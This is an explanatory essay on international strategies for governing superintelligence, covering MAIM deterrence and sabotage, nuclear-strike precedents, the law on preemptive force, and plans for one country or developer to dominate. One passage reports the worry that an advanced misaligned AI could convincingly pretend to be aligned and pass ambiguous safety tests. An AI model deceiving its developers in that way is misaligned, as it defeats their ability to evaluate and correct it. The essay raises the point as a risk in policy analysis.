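*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that governments would struggle to judge a rival's progress. They can count chips and data centres, but new algorithms and better training data may matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had needed relatively little computing power. Governments would also have to watch many companies at many sites.

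A government that misjudges a rival's AI work could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival is secretly rushing to build superintelligence, and that intelligence agencies would raise the alarm in 90% of such cases but also in 10% of years when the rival is doing no such thing. Only about a third of their alarms would be correct. Waiting for more evidence would prevent some mistaken attacks, but might leave too little time to stop a real attempt.

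There could be little time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, whereas some critics fear it could take only days or weeks. Even months may not be enough, given how long METR took to review Anthropic's models and OpenAI's leaders took to understand what their own agents were doing. A foreign intelligence agency would usually know less than METR or OpenAI's leaders did.

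Spying would be dangerous too, because an agent who reports on a company's progress can also steal its methods. A government that finds the agent will not know whether the aim was to monitor or to steal. Arnold also fears that each side might attack early because it expects the other to.

Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage would persuade rivals to accept them. MIRI finds this circular because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but under MAIM it relies on that threat to get inspections. MIRI concludes that the state might have to threaten unrelated targets to get them, which would be much more dangerous.

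### Would sabotage stop a project?

MIRI expects sabotage to delay AI projects without preventing them. Developers watch training closely and could return to a version saved before the damage. In two series of tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept making progress at a slower pace. Such exercises are weak evidence about what real governments would do.

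Partial damage might delay a project very little. If an attack destroyed 11% of the chips at the start of a four-month training run, the rest could finish it about two weeks late. Destroying half the chips would delay it by four months, unless the developer found replacements. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without nuclear weapons. The world has about 20 million frontier AI chips, enough for about 200 clusters of 100,000, though many belong to companies outside the two countries' leading AI projects.

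Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful even if it only slows a rival. A state that expected attacks would have to spend money on protection instead of research. They also say powerful states could block the supply chain for the best AI chips for months or years. This is plausible, but the attacker would often need the same suppliers, so blocking them could badly damage its own industry.

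*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND (2025), raises a further problem. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or an enemy destroys it, so it may have little to lose by continuing.

Let p be the chance that a project survives sabotage and succeeds. Let G be the gain from success, and L how much worse off a state would be after a failed attempt than if it had never tried. Trying is worthwhile if

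p × G > (1 − p) × L.

If the gain from success (G) is ten times the loss from failure (L), a state should try whenever its chance of success (p) is above about 9%, so sabotage would have to stop more than nine attempts in ten to deter it. If failure brings no extra loss, L is zero and any chance of success is enough. Leaders who are reluctant to risk large investments would be easier to deter. A rival could also raise L by threatening targets unrelated to AI, but that would make a general war more likely.

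### What force achieved against nuclear programmes

States have used both bombs and sabotage to stop others from getting nuclear weapons. The results vary a great deal.

| Action | Estimated delay | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, June 1981 | Historians disagree | Iraq began a secret weapons programme, which the 1991 Gulf War and UN inspections ended |
| Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria, September 2007 | No known attempt to rebuild | Syria did not retaliate |
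| The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges, 2009–10 | 18 months to two years, by American officials' estimates that the New York Times reported in 2012; some experts were sceptical | Iran replaced the machines and kept enriching uranium |
| Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, June 2025 | A few months (leaked American intelligence assessment, June 2025); one to two years (Pentagon, July 2025) | Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors |

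The Syrian case is the best argument for force, because one strike apparently ended the project. The Osirak raid destroyed a reactor that could have made plutonium, but in 2011 the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded that it had also led Iraq to begin a secret weapons programme. By 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

MIRI says Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. The 2025 attacks on Iran were much more destructive. Iran's government reported more than 1,000 deaths, and Iranian missiles killed about 30 people in Israel. After the attacks, inspectors lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium, so they knew less about the remaining danger.

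Scher and colleagues also cite the American and British bombing of Iraq in December 1998, after Iraq refused to cooperate with UN weapons inspectors. This case resembles the enforcement of an AI treaty more closely than the others do. The inspectors left just before the bombing and did not return for almost four years.

AI projects would be harder to stop than most of these programmes. Iraq and Syria each depended on one reactor built with foreign help, whereas a large AI company can spread its work over several sites. Bombing also cannot destroy every copy of a trained model, or what researchers have learned. If methods became ten times more efficient each year, a project that lost 90% of its chips could match its old capabilities within about a year with the chips it had left. Strikes on chip factories would slow rebuilding for longer, but would deprive much of the world of electronics.

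Whether a delay is worth a risk of war depends on the danger from AI and how well people use the extra time. Suppose a strike delays everyone by two years, and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. A 50% risk of extinction would fall by 9.5 percentage points, but a 10% risk would fall by only 1.9. With the 10% risk, a strike with a 5% chance of causing nuclear war would be worthwhile only if such a war were less than about two-fifths as bad as extinction. If the strike stopped only one of several rivals, the others could use the two years to catch up.

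### Retaliation between nuclear powers

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when their nuclear programmes were attacked. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964 but did not, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each power would threaten to sabotage or attack the AI projects of a rival that could destroy its cities.

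Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that the threat of retaliation might deter the saboteur. A 2018 American policy document said the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders could reasonably prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same kind of nuclear threat to show that vague red lines work. If that threat protects the American power grid, it may also protect American data centres.

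Wildeford and Delaney also compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim usually knows who launched it, and enough weapons survive to guarantee a devastating reply, but none of this is certain with AI sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that some of these differences don't matter, because MAIM relies on stopping a project early rather than punishing an attack, and a state can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out.

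They are right about that, but the difference also makes MAIM more dangerous. Mazarr argues that nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain from a first strike, because the other could always strike back. MAIM depends on striking first, and Rehman and colleagues warned that it could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja say the race creates these dangers with or without MAIM, and that agreed escalation ladders and inspections would reduce them. Governments could benefit from discussing what would provoke them. It is less clear that they should also promise to attack, because a government that has promised this publicly may feel obliged to attack even when the evidence is poor.

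Civilians would suffer even in a limited exchange. Many data centres host hospital records, payment systems and other ordinary services as well as AI, and an attack on a power plant that supplies one would also cut off the plant's other customers. Building data centres at remote sites would reduce direct deaths but not the loss of services and power.

### The law on striking first

The UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against each other, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and a state can defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers think a state may also act against an attack that is about to happen, but far fewer think it may use force against a threat that is still developing. In 1981 the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor.

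Training an AI is not an armed attack, but Scher and colleagues justify the use of force under their treaty as self-defence because they think the speed and scale of the danger may require states to act early. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could be an act of war. The moral argument has some weight, since a state that waited for the finished system to attack might be unable to defend itself. But the argument stretches existing law, and a government could use it to justify bombing almost any large data centre owned by a rival.

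An AI treaty could not make it legal to use force against a country that had refused to join, because its members could not consent on that country's behalf and the UN Charter takes priority over other treaties. The Security Council could authorise force against a smaller country, but the United States and China could each veto action against themselves. Covert sabotage is harder to classify because governments disagree about when a cyberattack counts as force. MAIM also depends on threats, and the Charter forbids threats of force as well as its use.

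### How likely is it to work?

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates a chance of about 25% that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) slows AI development by at least six months. The estimate assumes for simplicity that the United States is ahead. It is the product of three probabilities: a 70% chance that China comes to expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone builds superintelligence, a 60% chance that China then carries out effective sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States then backs down.

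The same figures imply a 17% chance (70% × 60% × 40%) that China carries out the sabotage and the United States does not back down. That would not necessarily lead to war, since American companies might rebuild under better protection. Delaney's numbers are personal judgements, but they show that if MAIM fails, the result could be much worse than a threat that has no effect.

MAIM also conflicts with efforts to make AI companies more secure. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM might not want companies to adopt the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals must be able to see and disrupt their projects. Hendrycks and colleagues still want companies to keep dangerous models away from terrorists. A company could in principle have defences that stop a criminal group but not a great power, but few companies would knowingly leave themselves open to China, and a government that feared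 sabotage would probably help them hide.

MIRI would move the red line much earlier, to the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Other states could detect these activities more easily and would have longer to respond. But companies have already built many such data centres, so governments would first have to agree which ones to close or inspect. Such an agreement would be close to the treaty Scher and colleagues propose. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention off-switches that rivals would control jointly, which would be far safer than missiles but would need the same kind of agreement.

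Mazarr proposes nearly the opposite of MAIM. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, and try not to fall far behind. They would also protect their data centres and infrastructure so that neither could gain much from a first strike. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience to discourage conflict.

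Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, giving no country a sudden chance to dominate the rest. If that is right, resilience is much safer than mutual threats of attack. Resilience offers less protection if a single company could lose control of a system that endangered everyone. Mazarr's plan includes hiding and dispersing data centres, which would make such a project harder for treaty inspectors to find and for any government to shut down.

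## One country or company prevailing and restraining the rest

Rivals of roughly equal strength can't safely attack each other's AI projects, because each can retaliate. A country or company far ahead of everyone else might be able to attack safely. Some people therefore propose building powerful AI first and using it to stop dangerous projects elsewhere, by persuasion if possible and by force if not. This would require what Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes that Bostrom meant a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. The plan appeals mainly to people who expect treaties to fail, because it doesn't need a rival's consent.

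### Three versions of the plan

The best-known version is an American national project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted one in *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected that by 2027 or 2028 the leading companies would merge, more or less voluntarily, into a project that worked for the Pentagon much as Boeing does. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. Close allies would join. Other countries could share the peaceful benefits if they gave up building superintelligence.

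In the "The Free World Must Prevail" chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner calls an early safety treaty "fanciful" because each side would be too tempted to cheat if being a few months behind could mean being behind forever. He would offer China a deal only once America was clearly winning. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs, and China would accept limits on its AI.

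Aschenbrenner was mostly forecasting what the government would do, and the government has not done it yet. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found that by May 2026 the companies had not merged, Congress had not approved the money, and no coordinated coalition of democracies existed. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* describes growing involvement by national security agencies but no formal project. In November Aschenbrenner told investors in his fund to expect "full-on superintelligence in 2028" (Dina 2026, *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'*). His letter backs Anthropic as an investment, but it is unclear whether he still thinks the government should run the development of superintelligence.

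Amodei's version, from his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, relies on a coalition of democracies. They would secure the chip supply, advance AI quickly and keep key resources from their adversaries. They would use AI to gain military superiority, and offer the benefits of AI to any country that supported their strategy. Carlsmith points out that the limits on autocracies would not be voluntary at first. Amodei's essay wasn't mainly about safety, but such a coalition could also enforce safety limits.

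In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei still wanted democracies to predominate so that they could contain autocracies. He was sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, except possibly on biological weapons. By September he still supported a coalition of democracies, but he also wanted them to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments on the pace of development.

In the third version, a single developer acts for everyone. Yudkowsky argued in a 2022 essay, *AGI Ruin*, that whoever first aligned a powerful AI would have to use it for a "pivotal act" that stopped anyone else from building an AI that destroyed the world. His example was an AI that builds microscopic machines to destroy every GPU, the type of chip used to train AI. He said he would not choose this act, but used it to show how drastic an act would be needed. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, objected the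 same year that a company planning such an act would alarm everyone else, making cooperation harder and conflict more likely.

Yudkowsky no longer proposes this as a solution. A pivotal act needs an AI its makers can trust, and he no longer thinks today's researchers should try to build such an AI. He now wants governments to stop dangerous projects by law.

### What has to go right

For this plan to work, a country or company must gain a lead, protect it, make its AI safe while racing, use the AI to become dominant, restrain the others, and then give up or share its power. If each of these six steps had an 80% chance of success, assuming the earlier ones had succeeded, the plan would have about a 26% chance of working. Each step would need about a 96% chance for the plan to have an 80% chance overall. Some failures would also be worse than others, since getting ahead with a misaligned AI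 could kill everyone, whereas never getting ahead would leave the world in a race.

Aschenbrenner hopes for a lead of about two years, much longer than the gap of several months between American and Chinese models in 2026. He thinks China could compete by stealing American methods and building power stations faster. Money alone might not produce a lead. Barnett and Scher note that the project could run short of compute, or that AI researchers could speed up progress less than hoped.

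A lead is also easy to lose. Aschenbrenner believes someone could explain the key methods behind a frontier model in a one-hour call, so one spy could give away years of work. He wants the government to vet the researchers, monitor them constantly and guard the data centres. The risk of theft is a good reason for the government to help with security, and companies could accept that help without merging. But heavy secrecy would make it harder for outside scientists to find faults in the AI.

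Safety depends on the leader being willing to use its lead to slow down. Aschenbrenner suggests it might have to pause for six months during an "intelligence explosion", when AI is rapidly improving AI. Even if safety work removed half of the remaining risk each year, six months would lower a 50% risk only to 35%. AI systems doing the safety research might reduce the risk faster, but the project would have to trust them. Barnett and Scher warn that developers might not know they had built a misaligned system, because an advanced one could convincingly pretend to be aligned. A government that had just received a report of Chinese progress would also be under pressure to treat an ambiguous test result as a pass.

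A country or company with better AI than its rivals would still have to design and build new weapons before it could dominate them, and Aschenbrenner expects the rivals to have a strong incentive to disable its data centres first. He also thinks superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, and could even find and disable an enemy's nuclear weapons before they were used. Amodei also doubts that nuclear deterrence would hold, though he is less certain. Aschenbrenner compares the leader's advantage to that of the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, which had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's and destroyed more than 3,000 tanks while losing 31. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition already had its equipment.

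Barnett and Scher suggest that a project determined to prevail over its rivals should aim for one specific advantage instead of general superintelligence, such as an economic lead gained by selling AI workers. A less capable AI would be less dangerous if misaligned, but it would also be less likely to give its owner control over a nuclear-armed rival.

A dominant country or company could restrain others without showing them its own research, which would avoid the secrecy problem that makes joint decisions to resume development so hard. It would still have to find hidden chips and researchers, and the countries it restrained would have more reason to hide them than members of a voluntary treaty would.

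The system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons is better evidence for an agreement between rivals than for dominance by one of them. Aschenbrenner cites it to argue that American leadership is "the only path that's been shown to work", but the United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. Five countries had tested one before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, and the Americans and Soviets had negotiated that treaty together.

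The last step is giving up power. Aschenbrenner expects private companies to take over civilian uses once the danger has passed, while the government keeps the military ones. But the government would decide when the danger had passed. China would also have to trust the United States to keep a promise of non-interference, even though nobody could punish it for breaking that promise. In 1946, the United States made a similar offer to give up its atomic weapons once a system of international control was working. The Soviet Union refused to accept inspections and controls while the Americans still had the bomb.

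### The danger of a winner

Even if all the technical steps succeeded, a few people could end up with more power than anyone has ever had. A ruler today needs soldiers, police and officials, who sometimes refuse orders. Aschenbrenner fears that a dictator with obedient robot police would never have to worry about a coup or a rebellion. An elected president with such robots would also no longer need people who might refuse orders.

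Amodei takes this danger more seriously in 2026. He ranks China's government first among those who might seize power with AI, but democracies with advanced AI second, ahead of other autocracies and AI companies. He worries that because AI tools need so few operators, a handful of people could run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. A company that carried out a pivotal act would face even fewer checks than a government, since it would not answer to voters and might have put itself beyond the reach of any court.

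A well-meaning winner could also do lasting harm. Aschenbrenner says he believes in democracy because he does not know which values are right and wants societies to keep correcting their errors. The same reasoning is an argument against letting any one country, even a democracy, settle the world's future.

### Could a technology justify global policing?

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom makes the strongest general case for a worldwide power to stop dangerous work. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people don't know how to uninvent a technology.

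Nuclear weapons might have been what Bostrom calls a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. They need materials that are hard to produce, but nobody knew this before physicists had studied the question. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and an electric current. If one person in a million wanted to use one, that would be about 8,000 people today, and punishing them afterwards would not save the cities they bombed.

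A world with such a technology would need policing good enough to stop almost anyone before they used it. If governments could also destroy civilisation by competing with each other, it would need effective global governance as well. Bostrom imagines an extreme version of this policing in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI alerts officials to suspicious behaviour. He does not recommend building this system, but he argues that the possibility of such a technology is a reason to develop the capacity for stronger policing and global governance, which people must weigh against the risk of tyranny.

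One objection is that such control might be as bad as the danger it is meant to prevent. In a 2008 essay on totalitarianism, the economist Bryan Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last for another thousand. He reasoned that totalitarian states have often weakened when their people and leaders could see freer, richer countries abroad, and a world government would leave no such countries. Another objection is that nobody can identify a civilization-destroying technology beforehand, so people would live under surveillance indefinitely because of a danger that might not exist.

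For superintelligence, Bostrom's argument currently supports much less than universal surveillance, because governments can monitor data centres without monitoring homes. They would have to choose between universal surveillance and the risk of catastrophe only if a home computer became enough to build it. Bostrom also doesn't argue that one country should do the policing. Racing for dominance would mean hurrying to build a technology that might be what he calls a black ball, one that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

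### Stopping AI without owning it

Carlsmith separates the power to stop a project from control of the AI it produces. A domestic regulator modelled on the FAA could stop a project but would not control its AI. In a national project, the same institution would own the AI, decide whether it was safe and have the most to gain from approving it.

It is harder to keep AI developers separate from those with the power to stop others when the developers are countries, because rivals have no neutral regulator they trust with their secrets. Carlsmith sees two tempting ways around this. Countries could merge their work into one international project, or one country could become strong enough to impose the rules. Either way, whoever controls the AI would also have the power to stop others.

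Nuclear history has examples of both designs. The American plan of 1946 would have let an international authority own or manage the most dangerous atomic facilities. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, mostly inspects facilities that states own and reports violations to governments. It has less power than that authority would have had, which makes it safer, but it can't stop a determined state by itself. An AI inspectorate would have the same weakness, and the countries enforcing its findings should not depend on a monopoly on advanced AI.

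### Would safeguards hold?

Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, setting expiry dates and requiring transparency. Aschenbrenner would have the Senate confirm the project's leaders, and Amodei wants oversight from outside the executive branch. Aschenbrenner argues that courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained the American military for centuries, whereas the special governance of AI companies failed its first test. His criticism of the companies is fair, but AI could replace those officers, so divided oversight would have to be built into the AI systems, for example by making dangerous systems unusable unless several institutions approved.

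Expiry dates are a useful limit on a regulator, because its legal powers end when the law does. They would constrain a dominant military project much less, because it would still have its weapons after the date passed. Transparency conflicts with keeping the lead secure. For example, Congress as a whole knew nothing of the Manhattan Project, and neither did the vice president. A project could publish its rules and the names of those who can give orders while keeping its methods secret, but outsiders would struggle to check whether it obeyed the rules.

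Supporters of restraint reply that an unrestrained race concentrates power too. Amodei expects AI that builds better AI to give the leader an advantage that may keep growing, and Aschenbrenner thinks company heads could gain the ability to overthrow the American government. Carlsmith adds that a slowdown could give democracies time to strengthen their checks and balances. This is a convincing argument for regulating the companies but a much weaker one for a national project, which would move the concentrated power without dispersing it.

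A government could prepare for a crisis without committing to winning the race. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a RAND strategy in which the United States keeps its options open, partly by investing in safety and in technology to verify agreements. Barnett and Scher say that even a national project could change course and work on enforcing a halt, and that merging American developers would leave fewer of them to stop. They want the leaders of any such project to decide beforehand which warning signs would make them turn back, since they would find it hard to do so in the middle of a race.
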